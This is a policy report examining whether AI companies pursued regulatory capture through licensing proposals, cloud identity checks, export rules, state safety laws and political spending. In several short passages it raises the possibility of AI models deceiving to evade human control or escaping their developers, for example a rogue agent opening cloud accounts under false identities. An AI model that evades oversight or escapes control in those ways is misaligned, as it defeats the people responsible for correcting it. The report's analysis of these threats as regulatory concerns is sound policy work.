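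Hinton's reply rebuts the claim that companies invented the fear, but not the claim that they were using it. LeCun's version of the charge allowed for sincere scientists. Ng and LeCun had shown at most that some companies stood to gain from licences, which has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, argued by contrast that technology companies had obstructed regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens". *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reported the remark in September.

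### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Records from the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act, support Russell's view. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses records of OpenAI's contacts with European officials, obtained through freedom of information requests. Some drafts of the Act suggested treating general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Three OpenAI employees met officials in June 2022 and expressed concern about this, and the company sent a seven-page paper in September.

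OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. The company asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without a long official assessment. The request about safety updates has an obvious safety rationale, but the others would mainly have reduced OpenAI's obligations.

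The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The records don't show that OpenAI's paper decided the matter, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties. Those two wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks, which would have shifted the burden from large developers to their often smaller customers.

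OpenAI replied that European policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the goal of safe AI. Its paper came out two months before ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, so the company may have changed its mind by the time of the hearing. But in May 2023, the same month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

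Both positions can be held consistently, because the European draft would have applied to products already on sale, while Altman's licence was for more dangerous models still to come. Still, OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models while resisting them on its current ones. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum. Under this report's definitions, the Brussels lobbying was an attempt at weakening capture if the duties it removed would have served the public, which is disputed.

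### From licensing to "disastrous"

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law in September 2023 that included a licensing body, but Congress never enacted it. When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Donald Trump was president again and Senator Ted Cruz, an opponent of AI regulation, chaired the Commerce Committee. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

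The question's wording made that answer likely, since few witnesses would defend a process described as heavy-handed. Altman also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he did not mention that he had once proposed prior approval himself. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

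Another of Altman's answers at the same hearing is harder to attribute to the wording of the question. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The heads of the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. Altman said, "I don't think we need it," though he said it could help. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took him to mean that the industry could develop its own standards and guardrails.

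More than three years after the first hearing, the United States still had no licensing system for AI models. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had a voluntary framework under which officials could examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had submitted its forthcoming Astra model, the first it had rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Altman called the review productive and said such cooperation would matter more as models improved. He also condemned the use of "doomerism" to gain power or control, which is close to what Ng and LeCun had accused him of.

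### Why OpenAI stopped asking

A company that wanted licences as a barrier to entry should have kept asking for them. By May 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI had a larger business to protect and could more easily pay for compliance. OpenAI's retreat from licensing is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that it had a lasting plan to exclude rivals. But it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted in 2023, because companies also drop proposals they can't get adopted or no longer need.

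Changed politics explain much of the shift in Altman's position. In 2023 senators from both parties were competing to show concern about AI, and Lindsey Graham came close to offering Altman a licensing agency. In 2025 the committee's chairman regarded even voluntary standards as disguised regulation. The blogger thezvi guesses in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But politics did not oblige him to go further against regulation than the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, who endorsed federal standards at the same hearing.

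Altman may also have changed his beliefs about the danger or about government. A change in his beliefs about the danger is less likely, because he had justified licences by the power of future models, and the models of 2025 were much more powerful than those of 2023. In 2026 he was still saying that government testing would become more important. He may instead have lost faith in Congress. He told Axios that he had expected it to act after his first testimony, and that people find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

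The least flattering explanation is that Altman never meant the request seriously. Asking for an agency that Congress was unlikely to create committed OpenAI to little and made it look responsible, while its paper to Brussels had sought lighter duties in a law that was actually advancing. But Altman gave the senators specific tests and thresholds, and OpenAI employees helped write a detailed paper on the subject. Marcus, who sat beside him at the hearing, said his fears were sincere, but that is weak evidence because Altman could have had those fears without meaning the proposal. OpenAI's private messages to senators in 2023 would be better evidence.

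OpenAI could also have wanted a barrier in 2023 and had good commercial reasons to oppose one by 2025, because the barrier had lost its value. Altman told the 2025 hearing that American models were ahead of China's by "not a huge amount of time". An American licence would have delayed OpenAI's releases without stopping Chinese developers from publishing open-weight models that OpenAI's customers could use instead. Salop and Scheffman's strategy of raising rivals' costs is least profitable when customers have such alternatives.

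Changed politics and commercial interest together explain the reversal better than a change of belief does. OpenAI's record supports the charge that it tried to weaken regulation more strongly than the charge that it tried to use regulation to shut out competitors. It lobbied in Brussels for specific changes to a pending law, while its call for licences never got beyond a proposal.

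## Identity checks and licences for cloud computing

Nine days after Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models, Microsoft endorsed the idea and proposed licences for data centres too. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a milder rule that would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Since 19 November 2026 the department has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The evidence that these rules benefit the largest cloud companies varies a good deal from rule to rule, although critics can make that charge against any of them.

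### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides AI into three layers: the applications people use, the models behind them, and the data centres where the models run. Microsoft thought existing law could deal with most applications, but it proposed licences for the most capable models and for the operators of data centres used to test or deploy them. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and perhaps show that they complied with export controls.

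Microsoft borrowed the rest of the plan from banking. Banks must verify their customers' identities, judge how risky each customer is, and watch for suspicious transactions. In Microsoft's version, the developer of a powerful model would have to "know the cloud" by running the model only in licensed data centres. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who the customer was. Cloud operators might also have to tell a regulator when someone rented enough computing power for a large training run. In its voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) promised to support both a licensing regime and wider know-your-customer duties.

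The plan has a serious safety rationale, because a data-centre operator can cut off a model even when its developer cannot or will not. Microsoft wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, to run only in licensed centres, where the operator could apply a "safety brake" independently of the developer. A government worried about rogue agents would want something similar. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) also recommended that companies that rent out computing power check their customers.

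A large cloud provider could still benefit from the plan. Under the "know the cloud" duty, developers of the most capable models, who are among cloud providers' most valuable customers, could not rent from an unlicensed provider, however cheap it was. Microsoft already had much of the necessary staff, with nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. It had also invested in OpenAI and built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, so it had an interest in who got licences at two of the three layers.

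Microsoft said that licensing would leave developers with several providers to choose from, and that a developer could build its own data centre if it met the standards. A small cloud company that hosted only ordinary models would not need a licence. The companies at risk were newcomers that rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips used for AI, and compete with Microsoft for the customers the licence would cover. Altman told the Senate that smaller developers should be spared, but the requirements Microsoft listed for a data-centre licence did not vary with the operator's size.

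Requiring identity checks on customers is less useful than licensing for keeping rivals out. A provider can start the checks without waiting for permission, and based on the government's figures, most providers could probably afford them.

### What the 2024 proposal required

The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 originated with President Trump, not Microsoft. He ordered them in January 2021, more than two years before Microsoft's blueprint, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report some AI training.

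The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) sets out the proposal. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Every American company that rents out servers, storage or similar infrastructure, including resellers, would have had to follow a written programme:

1. Collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. A company would also have to name anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it.
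2. Work out whether the customer or any of these owners was foreign. If all were American, the checks ended there.
3. Verify the identity of foreign customers and owners, with documents or by other means, and have a procedure for those who failed, such as refusing or closing the account.
4. Keep the verification records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify to the department every year that the programme was up to date.
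5. Tell the department when a foreign customer rented computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The training report would have contained the customer's details and the existence of the training run. No one needed permission to train a model, so this was a customer identification requirement with a reporting duty. However, the department could investigate a foreign country or person and then restrict or ban their accounts. The department left the technical threshold for reportable models to later rules.

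Rogue AI was a minor concern in the proposal. Its definition of a risky model included systems that could evade human control through deception, but the reporting duty covered only foreign customers. If an American developer such as OpenAI had trained such a model on rented chips, its cloud provider would not have had to report it. The checks might have stopped an escaped agent from opening an account under a false foreign identity, but not from using its developer's account or stolen machines.

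The department refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the whole network. A provider could apply for an exemption if it ran an approved programme against abuse of its services, and a reseller could adopt its supplier's identity programme instead of writing one. Another provision probably helped multinationals more. Companies and other commenters had asked the department in 2021 not to treat American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, and it agreed. A large cloud company might have used a subsidiary to serve some foreign customers outside the rule, although one that resold its parent's service could still have counted as a foreign reseller, with identity checks of its own.

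### What the checks would have cost

The department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on a core group of 25 cloud providers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services. About 99% of those 1,812 resellers were small businesses.

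The estimates for a single company are more useful. The department assumed that an operations manager, at $118 an hour including overheads, would take 20 minutes to check a new foreign account, or about $39 per check. A company would also have fixed costs for lawyers and managers to read the rule, design the programme, update it and certify it each year. With one-off costs spread over ten years at 7%, the department's figures add up to about $8,100 a year for a company that updates its programme once a year and about $44,700 for one that needs three longer updates. A company with foreign resellers would pay up to about $13,100 more.

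The table applies these figures to four providers. The department assumed that each company opens between 100 and 1,000 foreign accounts a year. A global cloud company probably opens far more, so the table uses an invented figure of 100,000 for the largest provider.

| Provider | New foreign accounts a year | Fixed costs a year | Checks a year | Total cost per new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, simple programme | 100 | $8,097 | $3,894 | $120 |
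| Small, complex programme | 100 | $44,737 | $3,894 | $486 |
| Medium, complex programme | 1,000 | $44,737 | $38,940 | $84 |
| Large, complex programme and foreign resellers | 100,000 | $57,830 | $3.9 million | $40 |

On these assumptions, a small provider pays between three and twelve times as much per account as the large one, so critics are right that compliance costs fall more heavily on small providers. But the sums are tiny compared with the $5 million programme in the earlier example, and a provider that can afford a hall full of GPUs would not leave the business over $45,000 a year.

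The $39 check could do more harm than the fixed costs. A web host that sells small servers at $5 a month would spend nearly eight months of a new customer's payments on it. The proposal also covered free trials, so a host could spend $39 on a customer who never paid anything. For a GPU cloud with a few hundred large customers, the checks would be a minor expense. The burden therefore depends more on how much each customer spends than on the provider's size.

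Large companies sell cheap accounts too, but they can automate the work. If software cut the manager's time to two minutes, the check would cost about $4. A company with 100,000 new accounts a year would save about $3.5 million, which could pay for substantial software, while a company with 100 would save $3,500. Small hosts could narrow the gap by buying the service from a specialist.

### Why cloud companies opposed the checks

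Amazon Web Services, the biggest cloud provider, objected to the checks, which the largest cloud companies should have welcomed if they had seen them as a barrier to entry. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company asked the department to clarify the plan and argued that the rule would work against national security. Amazon expected customers to move to foreign cloud providers or to less secure machines on their own premises, and thought the checks would divert resources from better ways of stopping attacks.

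CCIA (2024), a trade association that represents large technology companies, also doubted that the checks would work. It warned that they would make American providers less competitive abroad and that the department might be exceeding the powers Congress had given it. It thought the AI reports would damage trust in American cloud companies, and that defects in the exemption process would make exemptions hard to get.

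Smaller companies also objected to the rule. The i2Coalition, which represents web hosts, data centres and other infrastructure companies, said the rule would "do much more harm than good". It criticised the broad scope, the lack of compliance standards and the absence of evidence that the checks would work. It also called the department's cost analysis flawed. The analysis left out the loss of customers who would switch to foreign providers rather than hand over their details, a cost that worried Amazon.

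The commenters' motives are easy to guess, but their argument about foreign competition is somewhat convincing. Customers could have moved to a foreign company that ran its own data centres abroad, since it would not have had to make the checks. This helps explain why even a provider with a cost advantage over small American hosts would prefer no rule. The claim that the checks would not work is harder to assess. In 2021 commenters had generally supported checking customers' identities, though some predicted that skilled attackers would get around them.

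Microsoft had promised to support wider know-your-customer duties, and the proposal gave it a chance to do so. It is unclear whether Microsoft backed the text, or whether Google's position differed from that of the trade associations. A filing or private message from Microsoft in favour of the rule would make its 2023 blueprint look both more sincere and more profitable for the company.

Amazon and the trade associations opposed the checks, which is good evidence against exclusionary capture in this case. Their opposition may be an example of weakening capture, if the checks would have made the public safer. The industry had won some concessions before the proposal appeared. The department let each provider design its own checks according to risk, as commenters had asked in 2021, and dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after public feedback.

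The department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the basis for the training reports, but kept the 2021 order on identity checks. It is unclear whether the department still intends to finish the identity-check requirements. Customer checks have also become part of export control. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security required companies seeking to export certain advanced chips to show that the recipient would screen remote users, and to list remote users located in or controlled from China, Russia and six other places.

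### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

Export controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives military and intelligence reasons: Chinese companies could use the computing power to train models that help with weapons, spying, cyberattacks or disinformation. Rogue agents are not among the reasons, and an American company can rent as many chips as before even if it controls its agents badly.

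The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Unlike the 2024 proposal, this is a licensing system, in which officials decide each application case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The count covers the chips that serve the restricted customers, and data centres that work together are counted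 as one. A medium-sized GPU cloud with a single large Chinese customer can reach the threshold, though a very small one cannot.

Most of the paperwork falls on chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories. They must investigate who owns and controls their customers, including indirect owners. If a data centre takes on enough Chinese business after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days to get one if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts people see online.

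There is no official estimate of the cost per customer under this rule comparable to the 2024 figure of $39, which is a poor guide. A lawyer can take days to trace a company's ultimate parent through several countries, though a GPU cloud may have only a few customers large enough to matter. A large provider can employ specialists for this work and spread their salaries over many contracts. For a smaller provider, a delayed or refused licence is a greater risk than the cost of the checks. A provider that rents half its chips to one Chinese customer could lose half its revenue while officials consider the application.

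Another part of the rule gives incumbents a clearer advantage. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. Amazon, Microsoft or Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption depends on nationality, so it also covers small American GPU clouds, but the largest American companies have the most money to build abroad.

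This advantage does not prove that the cloud companies asked for the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its drafting. The release does not identify anyone who lobbied them. The rule took effect before the public could comment, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond, so the record of what changes large clouds, smaller GPU clouds and Nvidia want is still incomplete.

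Identity checks and licences affect American companies differently. A large cloud company loses some Chinese business but gains protection from competitors in five growing markets. A GPU cloud with no Chinese customers gets the same protection and pays for little more than the checks. Nvidia has more to lose, because it sells chips to both American and foreign clouds and can lose a sale each time a licence is refused. It also has to find out how its customers will use the chips.

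The companies had already faced a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. It offered approved companies a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries, which suited the largest cloud companies. Nvidia was among the rule's loudest critics. As Morrison Foerster recounts, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally withdrew it.

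## What AI companies lobbied for on state safety laws

Congress never enacted the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, but legislators in three states passed safety bills for the largest AI developers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, while California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 became law. The companies' positions on these bills are better evidence of their views than Senate testimony, because a company that supports a bill close to passage may soon have to obey it. None of the four bills would have required a licence, so this evidence shows how the companies respond to safety duties in general, not to licensing.

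### From SB 1047 to SB 315

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, pay for a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train such a model, including American customers, whom the 2024 federal proposal largely did not cover.

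A first fine for the most serious violations could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That meant a fine of up to $10 million if the computing power cost $100 million, and up to $100 million if it cost $1 billion. The costs of the audit and the safety plan varied less with the size of the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. People who worry about exclusionary capture usually have the opposite concern, that rules will burden smaller developers.

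Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

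New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the largest fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the act also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

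Illinois brought audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, describes it as modelled substantially on the other two laws. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, so the law applies directly to rogue agents. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own published plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass.

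| Bill | Main size threshold | Bans release of a model with unreasonable risk? | Outside audit? | Largest fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost over $100 million | Yes | Yes | 10% of the cost of training computation |
| SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million | No | No | $1 million |
| RAISE, as passed | Training costs over $100 million | Yes | Yes, according to NYU Stern | $10 million |
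| RAISE, as amended | Revenue over $500 million | No | No | $1 million |
| SB 315 | Revenue over $500 million | No | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation. The three laws that passed set the maximum at $1 million. A fine of that size would hardly affect such a company's finances, although the company might still fear the publicity.

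The change in threshold helped smaller companies. Ball (2025) warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more and more small companies as the technology improves. A revenue threshold avoids this and also spares a well-funded startup that trains a very large model before it has many customers. Altman's 2023 proposal did not offer that protection.

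### Who supported which bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that Congress should handle AI safety regulation and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Two former OpenAI researchers publicly replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when there was an actual bill.

Their complaint has some force. Altman had asked for strict rules on future models, and SB 1047 targeted such models, since few if any had reached its threshold in 2024. OpenAI could and did say that it wanted a federal law instead of a state one. But by May 2025, Altman opposed federal prior approval too.

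In a June 2024 letter, Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, because they cannot control what other people do with them. Google also opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against it, arguing that it would hurt startups. Very few startups spend $100 million on training a model, but many build on free models from companies such as Meta and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz also had a more direct interest, because it had invested in Mistral and xAI, which train large models. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, nevertheless supported the bill.

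In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm, the new state agency that would have overseen developers, and the requirement that cloud companies check customers' identities. Legislators made some of these changes, including dropping the agency, but kept the identity checks. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. Anthropic therefore weakened the bill but also improved its chances of becoming law.

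These requests would have reduced the duties on everyone, which a company seeking a barrier to entry would not want. Anthropic also wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which could have stopped large suppliers from favouring some customers over others. Anthropic reasonably said that the section had nothing to do with safety, but removing it also suited companies that sell access to models, including Anthropic.

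The table shows the companies' positions on all four bills. "Unclear" means the company's own position is not well documented. Technology trade groups lobbied against each bill.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Supported after signing | Supported |
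| Anthropic | Sought lighter duties, then gave qualified support | Endorsed before passage | Called it too broad in June 2025; supported after signing | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after signing | Opposed through a trade group, the AI Alliance | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Unclear |

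The companies became more supportive as the bills became less demanding. By 2025 the leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had said that a large company might like such a law because it adds little to the company's own costs and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". Under SB 53, those competitors would be other very large companies, such as Meta, rather than startups, because of the law's revenue threshold.

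A company's support for a bill after the governor has signed it is weak evidence of what the company wanted, because the company risks nothing and can't change the result. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is stronger evidence because it came while the legislature was still considering the bill.

SB 315 is harder to explain as a law that matched what companies already did, because its audits are new. Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill during its passage, and Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to do so. Erickson's objection that audits favour large developers over startups hardly applies here, because the law would not require companies below the threshold to pay for one. For the smallest company covered, an audit costing $2 million, an invented figure, would take at most 0.4% of revenue.

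Companies may also have given up little by supporting SB 315, because opposition would probably have achieved little. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A national company also benefits if states copy each other's laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws essentially a national framework. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws (preemption). After Congress failed to act, similar laws in several states were the next best option, and an OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the company was open to a coordinated approach by the states.

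OpenAI also backed a different Illinois bill that spring, SB 3444. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters such as mass deaths if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI accepted an audit with a predictable price but sought protection from liability that could be enormous, which fits Erickson's argument that liability would cost a large developer more than audits.

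### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

Older companies still spend more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year. Meta spent $26.3 million in all of 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). These figures cover all of a company's lobbying, and Meta lobbies on many issues besides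 AI.

The totals also don't show what position a company lobbied for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying subjects in the second quarter. A lobbyist could report safety standards as a subject after asking for stricter ones, weaker ones or none.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups that receive it say what they want. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for the 2026 midterm elections, including gifts to groups that do not have to name their donors.

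The best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, wants one national AI law instead of many state laws. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

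Most of the money came from people who want fewer rules, or at least fewer state rules. Anthropic's $40 million is an exception, and would be about a fifth of Campaign Legal Center's total. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) therefore quotes a mistaken claim from Brendan Steinhauser, the head of an AI safety group, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

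The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly and whom Leading the Future had named as its first target in November 2025. Earle reported that groups affiliated with Anthropic ran a $10 million effort to support Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC backing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

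The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI laws. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores largely over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and Lasher had his own supporters. Legislators elsewhere may still avoid sponsoring AI safety bills for fear of expensive attacks, even if the advertisements changed few votes.

Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic is spending money to shut out competitors, according to Earle. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That would explain the spending well if the rules burdened startups, but the law Bores sponsored applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the competitors it hinders are OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic may also have a commercial motive that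 doesn't depend on burdening startups, because a company that sells itself as the safe choice gains when customers and officials worry about safety.

### Expert interviews and news reports

Letters and donations reveal more about companies' positions than about their methods. When Wei and colleagues asked interviewees about methods, the most common answer was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews). The next most common were direct advocacy through meetings and events (13) and influence over academic research (10).

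Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. Those products have since become successful, so this reason no longer applies. The other, an economist, said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

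Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and found some of them through personal referrals. They conducted the interviews before any of the four state bills had reached a governor.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count signs of regulatory capture in news reports. They listed 27 "mechanisms", ranging from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms. They separately recorded the accompanying arguments. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

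The researchers drew 25 of the sample's articles at random from 100 they had collected in discussions about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' collection and in 3% of the Reuters reports.

The two readers often disagreed at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, agreed on at least one in another 44, and had none in common in 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a normal way to handle difficult texts, but another pair of readers might have reached a rather different number from 249.

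Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their list also makes it hard to compare the two forms of capture, because it has entries for resisting, avoiding and breaking rules but none specifically for asking for strict rules that keep competitors out. A company that asked for such rules would fall under "lobbying". Their results show that arguments against regulation are common in news about AI policy, which is consistent with the campaign against SB 1047, but they can't show that exclusionary capture is rare.

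### Evidence in public comments

Wei and colleagues also worried that companies would exploit their superior knowledge of AI. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined one place where companies could do this, the written comments that federal agencies invite before they make rules or issue guidance. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings left 2,664, of which 709 came from businesses.

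They used a language model to find every source cited in each comment, and statistical models to allow for the comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the proposal it addressed. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

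Companies did not overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in their comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information, but add that companies can also exert influence through the press, lobbying and testimony. A company that can meet a senator in person may have less need to cite evidence in written comments.

Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often, which suggests that companies leave much of the detailed legal argument to their associations. The associations also often fought state bills openly while some of their large members kept quiet.

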